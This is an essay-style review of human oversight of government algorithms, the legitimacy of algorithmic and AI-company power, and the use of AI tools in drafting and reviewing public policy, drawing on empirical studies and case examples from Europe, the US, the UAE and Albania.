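*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that these policies rely on people for tasks that research suggests they do badly, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they make faulty systems look safe and let agencies blame the reviewer when a system fails. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve.

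The usual explanation for poor oversight is automation bias, a tendency to trust a computer even when other evidence contradicts it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They gave participants a prediction to use in a decision and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The 605 people in the first experiment did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and the later experiments had the same result.

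In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a minority group, whatever the source of the advice. If caseworkers behave like this, they will correct the program's mistakes about some groups but accept its mistakes about others. The third experiment repeated the test on 1,345 civil servants and did not find the pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then recent news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of officials who hadn't heard of the scandal.

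These results show that people don't trust software more than they trust an expert. But people can trust experts too much, so human reviewers may still trust software too much.

Human reviewers have also had mixed results in more recent studies. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that didn't. Most people would expect a human overseer to catch discrimination before anything else, so this finding weakens the case for laws that rely on one. The participants did not work for the state, but there is no obvious reason a benefits officer would do better with the same information.

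An experiment in a Wisconsin court had a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed bail decisions in cases where chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score first. The scores did not make the decisions significantly more accurate, but replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse, so the human was worth keeping in that court.

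### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It replaced a 1995 rule that Danaher discusses, and like that rule it has large exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but it must then let that person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result. A statute can also authorise automation if it includes suitable safeguards, and a benefits office would normally use this exception.

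An office could try to exploit the word "solely" by hiring somebody to click "approve" on every refusal and then saying that a human had decided. European data protection authorities have said in guidelines that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in people's protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant and the lender would be unable to.

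This closes off one of the excuses in the chain from supplier to caseworker. If caseworkers refuse nearly everyone a supplier's program flags, the flag may count as the decision, even though a person signs the letter. The court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before it counts as drawing strongly on it. An office that wanted to stay outside Article 22 might therefore tell its caseworkers to overturn a few flags each month, which would improve its statistics but wouldn't necessarily help the people who were wrongly flagged. Where the article does apply, it mainly offers a human reviewer, so its value depends on whether reviewers do their job.

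### When review has helped

The best evidence that human reviewers can catch an algorithm's errors comes from Allegheny County, where a program scores reports of child neglect. For a time, a technical fault made the program show call screeners some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had taken the calls and could look up the family's records, so they had their own evidence about each case.

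Screeners in the same county also reduced a racial gap in investigations. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that the program alone would have sent Black children's cases for investigation at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children's. With the screeners deciding, the difference was 9 points. This shows that the screeners were not just repeating the score, but it doesn't prove that their individual decisions were better, since nobody knows the true rate of neglect in either group.

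Having separate information and being good at the task both seem to matter a great deal. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when they were not as good. So the more accurate programs become, the harder it will be to defend human review on grounds of accuracy. A claimant may still want a person to hear her out, which is a reason for human review that doesn't depend on accuracy.

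Having reviewers decide before they see an AI's advice can help too. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think first, in this way or others. Participants liked these designs least. Busy caseworkers would probably dislike them too, and their managers would probably object to the extra time.

An office can't learn much about whether its reviewers are paying attention from how often they agree with the program. The clinicians who agreed with more than 96% of the recommendations from Utah's acne AI may have checked each one carefully or only glanced at it. Airports use a better method, inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary luggage and counting how many the screeners catch. A benefits office could do the same with falsely flagged old cases in which it already knows the claimant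 was honest.

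## Who is entitled to set an algorithm's aims

Suppose a benefits office hides test files among the real ones to keep its reviewers alert, tells every claimant the true reason for a refusal, and reopens mistaken cases within a week. Its program still refuses every claim that scores above 0.65. Somebody chose that threshold over 0.80, which would mean fewer wrongful refusals but more fraud. If a consultant at the supplier made the choice, claimants can complain that she wasn't entitled to make it, even if they would have chosen the same threshold.

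### Lazar's three standards

Lazar argues that those who govern others need justified ends, proper procedures and the authority to govern. Most philosophers call that authority "legitimacy", but Lazar uses the word only for procedures.

Lazar thinks an official cannot skip the questions about procedure and authority by showing that a program does more good than harm. Suppose the head of the office sets the threshold alone and sets it well. Like the marketplace sellers under a kinder manager, claimants would still risk worse treatment next year, and they would still be the head's inferiors, with no say in the rules, however much money the program saved.

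Lazar accepts that a good enough result can override such complaints in a grave emergency. Otherwise, he argues, good results don't excuse an institution from resolving the complaints if it could do so without an unreasonable burden.

A defender of cost–benefit analysis could reply by counting insecurity and inferior status as costs. That works fairly well for insecurity, since risks vary in size, but less well for status, because people who have no say usually want one, and a larger benefit doesn't give it to them.

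Lazar's standards raise different problems for a company's feed and a state agency's risk score:

| | Company's feed | State agency's risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | Engagement, which earns the company money but may not be what users want on reflection | Less fraud, which lawmakers chose, at a cost in wrongful refusals that they may never have discussed |
| Procedures | The company can change the ranking overnight without asking anyone | Claimants can appeal, but may not learn the reasons |
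| Authority | The owners appoint the managers, and users have no vote | A statute empowers the agency, but perhaps not the supplier that set the threshold |

Lazar argues that a company can make reasonable decisions through good procedures and still lack the authority to govern. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But the board has its power only because Facebook decided to create it, so he concludes that it lacks that authority, which he thinks has to come from the community through democratic procedures.

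Nobody elects newspaper editors, and few people think they need a public mandate to choose a front page. Lazar can allow for this, because he accepts that people may decide as they like in some domains. The dispute is then over whether a feed is one of them. An editor decides what her own paper prints, while the owner of a large feed sets the terms on which millions of people reach one another. This difference is a convincing reason to treat Facebook differently from a newspaper, but it is much less convincing for a forum of two hundred model-railway enthusiasts, whose founder can surely ban politics without holding a vote.

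A company might also say that it needs no authority because it doesn't force anyone to do anything. Lazar answers with an imaginary online world, Pre-Emptopolis, where most inhabitants spend most of their time. Its software makes theft and assault impossible and blocks any message that breaks the designers' norms. The inhabitants never have to obey a law, because they can't break one, but they could still ask what gives the designers the right to choose the norms. If that is a fair question, then Danaher's definition of legitimacy is too narrow for feeds, because it covers only coercive public decisions.

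### Being good at a decision and being entitled to make it

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain that writers on automated decisions use "legitimacy" loosely. Some call a system legitimate if the public accepts it, and others if it is fair, accurate or efficient, or if experts run it.

Stone and Mittelstadt's counterexample is a friend who spends impulsively and likes risky investments. You are not entitled to manage her money, even if you have an excellent record as an investor, care about her and would manage it better than she does. Similarly, an audit can show that a fraud program is accurate without showing that its owner should have power over claimants. They accept that good ends can sometimes justify using power that nobody had a right to. Apartheid South Africa, for example, was an illegitimate state, but it was still right to enforce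 the law against murder.

On one account, legitimacy is a relation between the people who hold power through a system and the people subject to it. It depends on conditions that make this power compatible with everyone's freedom and equality. Those conditions vary with the kind of power, and much existing power already meets them. For example, an employer who is entitled to hire staff doesn't need new permission to sort applications with software.

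A new relation of power needs a new justification. When American courts adopted the COMPAS risk score, its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over who stays in jail before trial. That influence had belonged to the state. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has objected that AI creates no new need for justification when officials use it inside systems that already coerce people. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that in such cases either the parties or the power between them has changed. This seems right about COMPAS, but the test needs some limit, because a publisher whose textbook judges consult also gains a little influence over verdicts, and few people would say it needs a mandate.

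One possible source of justification is public reason, John Rawls's idea that the basic rules of a society must rest on reasons that no reasonable citizen would reject. Such reasons can support equal voting rights, but they are too general to settle how many harmless defendants a court may jail to stop one dangerous one. Reasonable people disagree about this, and would also disagree about 0.65 and 0.80.

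Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. They don't want the public to vote on technical details. Lawmakers forbid discrimination in insurance and decide who may sell it, for example, but insurers still calculate the premiums. A legislature could treat the benefits office similarly by ruling that genuine claims may make up at most 15% of the program's refusals. The present threshold would fail, because 400 of its 1,000 refusals are genuine claims. A threshold of 0.80 would just pass, with 60 genuine claims among 400 refusals. Statisticians would still choose the threshold, but they would choose it to meet an aim set by the legislature.

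Real democracies fall short of equal influence, since rich citizens have more than poor ones. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this and treat legitimacy as a matter of degree. That might not reassure housing claimants, who are among the people with the least influence over legislatures.

### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists often divide legitimacy differently, using terms they developed to assess the European Union. Fritz Scharpf distinguished *input* legitimacy, which comes from citizens' participation and government's response to them, from *output* legitimacy, which comes from policies that work. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) added *throughput* legitimacy, which comes from the process between them. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) judge it by how accountable and transparent the process is, and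 by how inclusive and open it is to groups outside government.

These roughly match Lazar's questions about who, how and what, but the two schemes differ over trade-offs. In the literature that Schmidt and Wood describe, good results can make up for little participation, and strong participation can make up for poor results. Good throughput can't make up for a lack of either, though bad throughput can discredit both. A fraud program that lawmakers authorised and that catches fraudsters therefore loses legitimacy if nobody can explain its refusals. Thorough documentation adds little legitimacy to a program that refuses the wrong people.

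Lazar would reject the first of these trade-offs outside emergencies. His view is more plausible for a permanent institution, because people who accept good results instead of a vote have no remedy when the results get worse.

The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari connect the stages through an argument from publicity. They start from Thomas Christiano's claim that people have an interest in being able to see that the state treats them as equals, as well as in being treated so. For an agency's decisions to be democratically legitimate, they argue, three things must hold:

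1. The decisions serve the ends that the democratic lawmaker chose.
2. They rest on reasons that connect those ends to the facts of the case.
3. The people subject to them have access to those reasons.

Machine learning has trouble meeting the second condition as well as the third. The police may fine a driver for speeding because they measured her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and sports car owners often speed. A program that refuses a claim because the claim resembles old fraud cases does something close to the latter, and publishing the program's code wouldn't make the resemblance a better reason for refusing the claim.

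Their conclusion is milder than one would expect from the argument. An agency may use machine learning if the decision to introduce it was public and reasoned, and if the bodies that hear appeals don't use it. This works for a program that only selects files for a caseworker to check, since a statistical reason can justify a closer look. It works less well when the program's score is the only ground for refusing a claim, because the claimant wouldn't get a proper reason until she appealed.

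### Whether users consent by staying

No statute gives a platform company its authority, so its most natural claim to authority is that its users agreed. Marichal (2025), in *You Must Become an Algorithmic Problem*, suggests viewing people's use of algorithms as a social contract. Users are "choosing to ride" the wave of content, even though it may feel as if it is washing over them. In doing so they give up what Marichal calls "curational autonomy", their control over which content they see.

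Consent normally has to be informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent to automated decisions often meets that standard. Someone who joined a social media platform ten years ago probably didn't read the terms of service she agreed to, and the company has changed how it ranks posts many times since. Leaving is also hard if her friends stay. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poor and marginalised people usually have the fewest alternatives, so their consent is worth the least.

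David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by living under it. He wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on board, though he was carried onto the ship asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave. The comparison exaggerates how hard it is for many users to leave Facebook. Someone who stays for the jokes and could easily give them up has probably consented well enough.

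Even perfect consent from every user would not cover the other people an algorithm affects. If a feed encourages politicians to post angrily, the results also affect people who have never opened the app. Consent therefore works best for something like a map app, which is easy to replace and has modest effects on outsiders, though residents of a quiet street might still object to the traffic it sends them.

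### The rules inside AI models

Companies that develop AI models are a harder case. They train their chatbots to follow rules of conduct, and describe this as making the model safe or "aligning" it with human values. Lazar argues that the rules are really meant to control users. For example, the company stops people from using the chatbot to get bomb instructions or to deceive a stranger through a fake romance.

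Few people would object to those two rules. But developers also have to decide what a chatbot will tell terminally ill users about assisted suicide, which some countries permit and others punish. A developer that gives the same answer everywhere overrides some countries' laws or some people's consciences, and one that varies the answer by country has to decide which laws deserve respect.

Lazar complains that developers concentrate on whether their models behave well, and decide alone and in secret how that behaviour should be set and by whom. The charge of secrecy is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Publication lets people criticise a rule, but it doesn't give them a part in making it. A published principle also leaves the model some discretion, and nobody can hold a model to account for abusing that discretion the way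 a legal system can hold a judge to account.

A developer can argue that it is entitled to decide what it sells, and that anyone who dislikes its rules can use another chatbot. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for social media feeds, because users can switch chatbots without persuading their friends to move too. It fails when all the leading developers adopt the same rule, or when users can't tell that a chatbot has left something out. Someone also has to choose how a model behaves, since answering everything is itself a rule.

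Stone and Mittelstadt's approach would have lawmakers set the limits and leave the rest to the companies. It leaves open which lawmakers should set them, since a chatbot's users live under many governments, some of which would order it not to mention their opponents.

### Asking the public

Developers have tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, produced over 1,100 proposals and some 38,000 votes. Researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a "constitution", Anthropic's term for a list of principles used in training, and trained a small model on it.

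About half of the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's own. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's list and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

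The participants had influence, but within limits that others set. All of them were American, although the chatbot also had users elsewhere. The researchers decided which statements to remove, how to merge similar ones, and how much agreement a statement needed. They kept statements that both main opinion groups supported, which excluded the most divisive proposals. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves the company to decide the questions on which people disagree most, where its right to decide is most in doubt.

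OpenAI's collective alignment project of August 2025 drew on more people outside the United States. Over 1,000 participants from various countries ranked possible answers to questions that involve values, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI's staff drafted changes and adopted only some of them.

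In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude. Its own staff wrote this one, with comments from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude. In all three cases the company chose whom to ask and what to do with the answers. In Schmidt's terms, these exercises improve throughput by making the process more open, and they add a little input. They don't meet Lazar's standard for authority, because the participants couldn't overrule the company and the public hadn't chosen them as its representatives.

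### What people accept

Researchers have also measured perceived legitimacy, usually by describing a decision procedure to people and asking what they think of it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes an influential German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich. In April 2019, each of 572 members of a volunteer panel read about one of three ways to divide the European Union's budget: politicians decide, an algorithm decides, or politicians approve an algorithm's proposal.

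Participants rated the algorithm alone lowest. It scored about half a point below the politicians on a five-point scale for whether citizens could influence the decision, and the mixed procedure scored about a quarter of a point below them. The mixed procedure did about as well as the politicians on the fairness of the process and the quality of the results. Starke and Lünich told participants that the algorithm would use all available data to deliver the best results, but did not say who would define "best". The experiment therefore measured how people react to an algorithm without being told who sets its aims.

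In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) tested a more realistic case, the choice of sites for wind turbines. They surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, with quotas for age, gender and education. In one version a citizens' council proposed the sites, and in the other an AI system did so using data that included local acceptance. A regional authority made the final decision in both. Participants thought the council gave citizens slightly more influence, but the team found no difference in their ratings of the process or the results. Presenting energy supply as a matter of national security didn't significantly change this.

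The human version was unusually participatory, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of AI. That also makes it more surprising that participants hardly distinguished between the two versions. A council lets residents argue with one another and change their minds, while the AI system only estimates what they will tolerate.

People's acceptance of algorithms also depends on the type of decision. *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?* (Raviv, 2025) used experiments within a national American survey and found that people were more willing to accept algorithms in decisions designed to assist. Opinion also varies with social position. In a global survey discussed in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers.

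Information about AI seems to influence people's views more than experience with it does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv had either a human manager or an "AI boss" assign tasks to more than 1,500 workers. Weeks later, having had an AI boss made little difference to the workers' views on AI in government decisions, while factual information about the technology changed those views significantly. An agency could therefore increase approval of its use of AI by choosing which facts to publicise.

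The design of a decision process can also raise people's approval of it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports an experiment with 181 people who all faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used an interactive display of other participants' experiences and predicted views considered the process more legitimate and trusted it more. Such a display could help people accept losing a fair vote. But it would presumably work just as well for an official who had no right to decide, since it changes what people understand about one another without changing who holds power.

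Stone and Mittelstadt give further reasons why approval is a poor guide to whether power is rightful. People stop questioning an institution once it is part of their daily lives, they tend to assume computers are objective, and companies keep many systems secret. The public admired Enron until it learned what the company was doing. Surveys are still useful, because low approval can push an institution to change and help campaigners get a system shut down.

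A favourable survey is evidence of what voters might support, but even if 80% of respondents approved of the 0.65 threshold, the consultant who chose it would have no more right to do so than before. Democracy also rests on what people think, but in an election every adult citizen may take part, the candidates have to argue in public, the result binds the government, and voters can reverse it a few years later. A survey collects the views of a sample of people, most of whom will never claim housing benefit, on a procedure that somebody else designed.

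## Arguments for and against giving AI a part in making policy

A legislature can set an aim, such as fewer wrongful refusals of housing benefit, but somebody still has to write the rules to achieve it. Suppose a ministry has to decide how the benefits office should treat a claimant's joint bank account. It publishes a proposal, 9,000 people comment on it, officials redraft the rule, and the minister signs it. An AI system could play any of four roles in this process.

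| Role | What the AI does | What officials still do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Sorts the 9,000 comments by theme | Weigh the comments and write the rule |
| Drafting | Turns the minister's wish to exempt carers into legal text | Check that the text does what she wants |
| Recommending | Compares six versions of the rule and proposes one | Accept or reject the proposal |
| Deciding | Puts one version into force | Reverse it, if they still can |

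An AI system can have more influence over policy than its role suggests. If it writes a summary for a minister and leaves out carers, she may never think of exempting them from the policy. If she signs every recommendation it makes without reading it, the AI is in effect making the decisions.

### What governments have tried

The British government's AI team built Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations by theme. Officials first used it live in 2025, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The government's published evaluation found that the tool and the officials produced nearly the same results. Later that year, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking its work, which is less than two seconds per response,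 so they can't have read them all.

Comparing the tool with officials is a sensible test of how well it sorts comments, but a weaker test of whether it would identify the one comment that ought to change the rule. For example, one of the 9,000 comments on shared accounts might be from a bank explaining that it offers carers no other way to pay a parent's bills. The tool could correctly file this under "carers" with forty complaints, and the minister would learn only that forty-one comments mentioned carers.

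American agencies also use AI on public comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. But Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that agencies often paid contractors to summarise comments before they used AI. It adds that agencies largely settle a rule before they ask for comments, and that industry groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. A poor summary therefore does less damage, because the comments would have changed little anyway.

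AI can also write the comments. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, describes how Southern California's regional air pollution authority rejected a proposal to phase out gas-powered appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. The authority might have rejected the proposal anyway, but such a campaign could easily mislead an agency that counts supporters and opponents by machine.

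The best-documented plan to have AI draft regulations comes from the US Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to use a version of Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted drafts ready for White House review within 30 days, and said Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce one. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. At a demonstration in December, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. One employee recalled that the document Gemini produced there looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would become law. Another said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

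The United Arab Emirates has a broader plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a system that the Dubai Media Office forecast would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* describes the white paper that followed in January 2026. The government wants to combine all the country's legislation and case law in one machine-readable copy, have AI look for gaps and conflicts in it and draft new laws, and monitor the effects of each law as they happen. Humans would set the limits and remain in command. The cabinet's secretary-general said in November 2026 that the government was still developing the system, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

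Al Amir (2026) reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that the Emirates also launched an AI adviser to the cabinet in September 2026. An adviser makes recommendations, and an American tool suggests how quickly these can become decisions. In July 2025, Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* described a plan by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk had led, to use an AI tool to help put half of all federal regulations, about 100,000 rules, on a "delete list". Staff would review the tool's suggestions. The housing department had already used it on 1,083 sections of its regulations, and this took under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*.

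Staff formally had the final say, but according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, they had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool, while agreement needed no explanation. This made agreement the default, much as some employees stay in a pension plan unless they fill in a form to leave. An official with sixty sections to review by Friday has a strong reason to agree with the tool on most of them.

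The plan was to finish by January 2026, the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration, but by then the government had come nowhere near repealing half its regulations. Meanwhile, the tool's scope had grown. Public Citizen describes a version called SweetREX that could pick the rules to cut, draft the repeals, analyse public comments on them and write the final text, with human approval only if the agency wanted it. If the same program proposes a repeal and summarises the objections, nobody may notice that it misunderstood the rule.

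Albania has given an AI system the highest title in government. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, a virtual assistant from a government website, as minister for public procurement, and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, but the government did not explain what human oversight there would be. Diella's title also exaggerates its task. Choosing the best bid for a road applies a policy that someone else has made, which is a much smaller power than deciding whether to build roads or railways.

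### The case for delegation

The argument for giving AI such work runs as follows:

1. Some policies are better than others by standards that don't depend on how anyone chose them.
2. AI systems do some policy tasks better than the officials who do them now.
3. Better results are a reason to give a task to whoever does it better.
4. For those tasks, no loss in procedure outweighs this reason.
5. Therefore, governments should give those tasks to AI systems.

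This resembles the case for rule by the wise that Estlund rejected, with software in place of wise people. It is easier to accept because it takes tasks one at a time, so someone could accept AI for sorting comments but not for deciding policy. It is also hard to deny, in extreme cases, that some policies are better than others. A rule that stops payments to honest carers and catches no fraud is bad even if every citizen had a say in it.

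The classic evidence that a program can outdo officials is a study of bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there had to decide whether each defendant was likely to miss her court date if released. Their decisions are hard to check because nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have shown up.

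The team worked around this by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since chance largely determined which judge each defendant got. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers could take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour was on record, and have a program jail the ten it rated riskiest. That leaves 80, as many as the strict judge released. If fewer of the program's 80 missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the program had chosen better.

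The team estimated that, across the whole city, the program could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more missed dates. It could reduce racial disparities in who went to jail at the same time. These estimates come from simulations, and the program was simple by present standards. In the later Wisconsin experiment, real judges who saw a risk score did not become significantly more accurate, so better predictions don't automatically lead to better decisions.

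Sunstein concluded from the bail study that judges give too much weight to the current charge, so they jail low-risk people accused of something serious and release high-risk people accused of something minor. He also thinks officials are noisy, meaning that two officials, or the same official on different days, will treat identical cases differently. Chomanski cites a study in which juvenile court judges gave harsher sentences after the local football team unexpectedly lost. Zarsky similarly suggests that automation could protect minorities from officials' hidden biases. Most of this evidence is about judges, however, and Chomanski acknowledges that researchers have studied policymakers' biases less.

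Defenders appeal to law and political theory to argue that the procedural losses are bearable. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American agencies could use machine learning, even to make rules, without breaking constitutional or administrative law. Officials keep control of the aim because they have to specify the program's objective.

In *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence*, Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020) considers whether AI could formulate policy for a whole society. He examines the objections that political participation is valuable, that machines aren't moral beings, and that policymaking must be transparent and accountable. He concludes that none of them rules this out, provided that people choose society's direction and fundamental goals and that mechanisms for control and backup exist. He assumes that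 AI will be good enough at making policy, which critics dispute.

### Goals that conflict

The bail study reports that a program could cut missed court dates by 24.7% or the number of people in jail by 41.9%. A city can't have both reductions in full, but it can choose something in between. Whoever sets the program's objective therefore has to decide how much a missed court date matters compared with a month in jail.

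The choice is easy to overlook once it is built into the software. According to documents described in Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), programmers set SweetREX to find rules that imposed costs on private companies, limited business innovation or used race-based classifications. A rule requiring better brakes on freight trains that carry chemicals, for example, costs the railways money but protects people who live near the track. A tool set to look for costs to companies will find the cost to the railways, but it isn't set to look for the protection. Staff may then receive a list of "burdensome" rules that looks like the result of an analysis but mostly reflects the instruction given to the tool.

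Coglianese and Lehr could answer that people can at least read an instruction. A minister who dislikes regulation will not usually write down how many injuries she would accept to save the railways a million dollars, though she must do so to give a program an explicit objective. This is a good reply, but it holds only if the instructions are published, and in this case the public learned of them from documents that journalists obtained.

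The reply also fits older programs better than language models. The bail program maximised one quantity. A language model asked to draft a rule on shared accounts follows instructions in ordinary words and fills in the rest from its training, perhaps including a view about how suspicious to be of people on benefits. American courts don't allow agencies to base a rule on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider. *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, points out that an agency using a commercial model could do this without knowing it. Agencies mostly buy AI under rules that treat the government as an ordinary customer, so they can't insist on seeing how the developer trained the model. The paper recommends a slower procedure that lets agencies negotiate for this information.

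A complete list of the model's training data would help, but it wouldn't show which parts had influenced a particular draft. Agencies could learn more by testing the model, for example by having it draft the same rule for pensioners and for the unemployed and comparing how much proof each version requires.

Skerry makes a more sweeping objection, that AI can't make the value judgments that rules require because it has no morals or human experience of its own. A defender can reply that a model might still predict most people's judgments very well, but that would not entitle it to make those judgments.

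### Tasks without an answer key

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. Nobody can check a housing policy this way. A ministry might measure how much fraud its new rule catches, but it won't easily find out how many carers gave up after reading the form.

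The bail study concerned an outcome that can be verified, usually within months, because a defendant either comes to court or doesn't. It is therefore weak evidence that AI can choose between prisons and drug treatment, where the results take years and other conditions change in the meantime. Coglianese, who defended machine learning in government in 2017, makes a similar distinction between tools. When ProPublica asked him about the use of a general-purpose language model to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, he doubted that such models were reliable enough "for something as complex and involved as this".

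Human officials have no answer key either, so a critic has to show that AI does worse than they do. Governments can also find some of the missing answers by experiment. The ministry could introduce one version of the shared-account rule in ten districts and another in ten more, then count the wrongful refusals under each. Policy work also includes many small tasks whose results someone can check, such as finding every statute that mentions shared accounts. The objection is therefore much stronger against using AI to recommend or decide policy than against using it to look things up.

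Governments report time savings more readily than other benefits of AI because time is easy to measure. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports such savings at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Faster reviews are valuable if they are as careful as slower ones, which the time saved doesn't show.

### One mistake everywhere

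Suppose 50 councils each write their own rule on shared accounts, and each has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake. On average, five councils get it wrong, and their residents can point to the other 45 for a better rule. If all 50 instead adopt a draft from the same AI model, which has a 5% chance of making the mistake, the average falls to two and a half. But the councils would then all be right or all be wrong, so there is a 5% chance that every council makes the mistake and residents have no better rule elsewhere to point to.

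Sunstein's point about noise is the best reply. When 50 councils differ, two carers in the same position can be treated differently because they live on opposite sides of a council boundary, which is also unfair. A shared mistake also needs only one correction. AI adds nothing to the risk where a national ministry already writes one rule for the whole country. It adds the most risk where separate bodies used to reach their own conclusions, including where an agency, the court that reviews it and the charity that challenges it all consult the same model. Using different models reduces the danger, though models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Introducing a rule in a few places first is probably better protection.

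### Who controls the system

A minister who uses an AI program to help make policy needs fewer of the officials who might have resisted her, and whoever writes the program's instructions gains the power those officials used to share. SweetREX, one such program, was named after its creator, a third-year economics undergraduate.

Rama argued that Diella would take power away from corrupt officials, since software can't accept a bribe or favour a relative. That is a serious argument in a country where corruption in public contracts is a long-standing problem. But people still write the criteria for a tender, enter the bids and maintain the software. In December 2025 a court placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest, on allegations of rigging tenders. The allegations concerned the agency's own contracts, not Diella's decisions, but they suggest that corruption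 could move to the people who control the software.

Defenders can argue that software leaves better evidence than a conversation in a minister's office. An agency could log every instruction and every change to the criteria, and an auditor could later establish who had rigged a tender. This would make abuse riskier, as long as the people who control the system don't also control the log.

### Officials who only proofread

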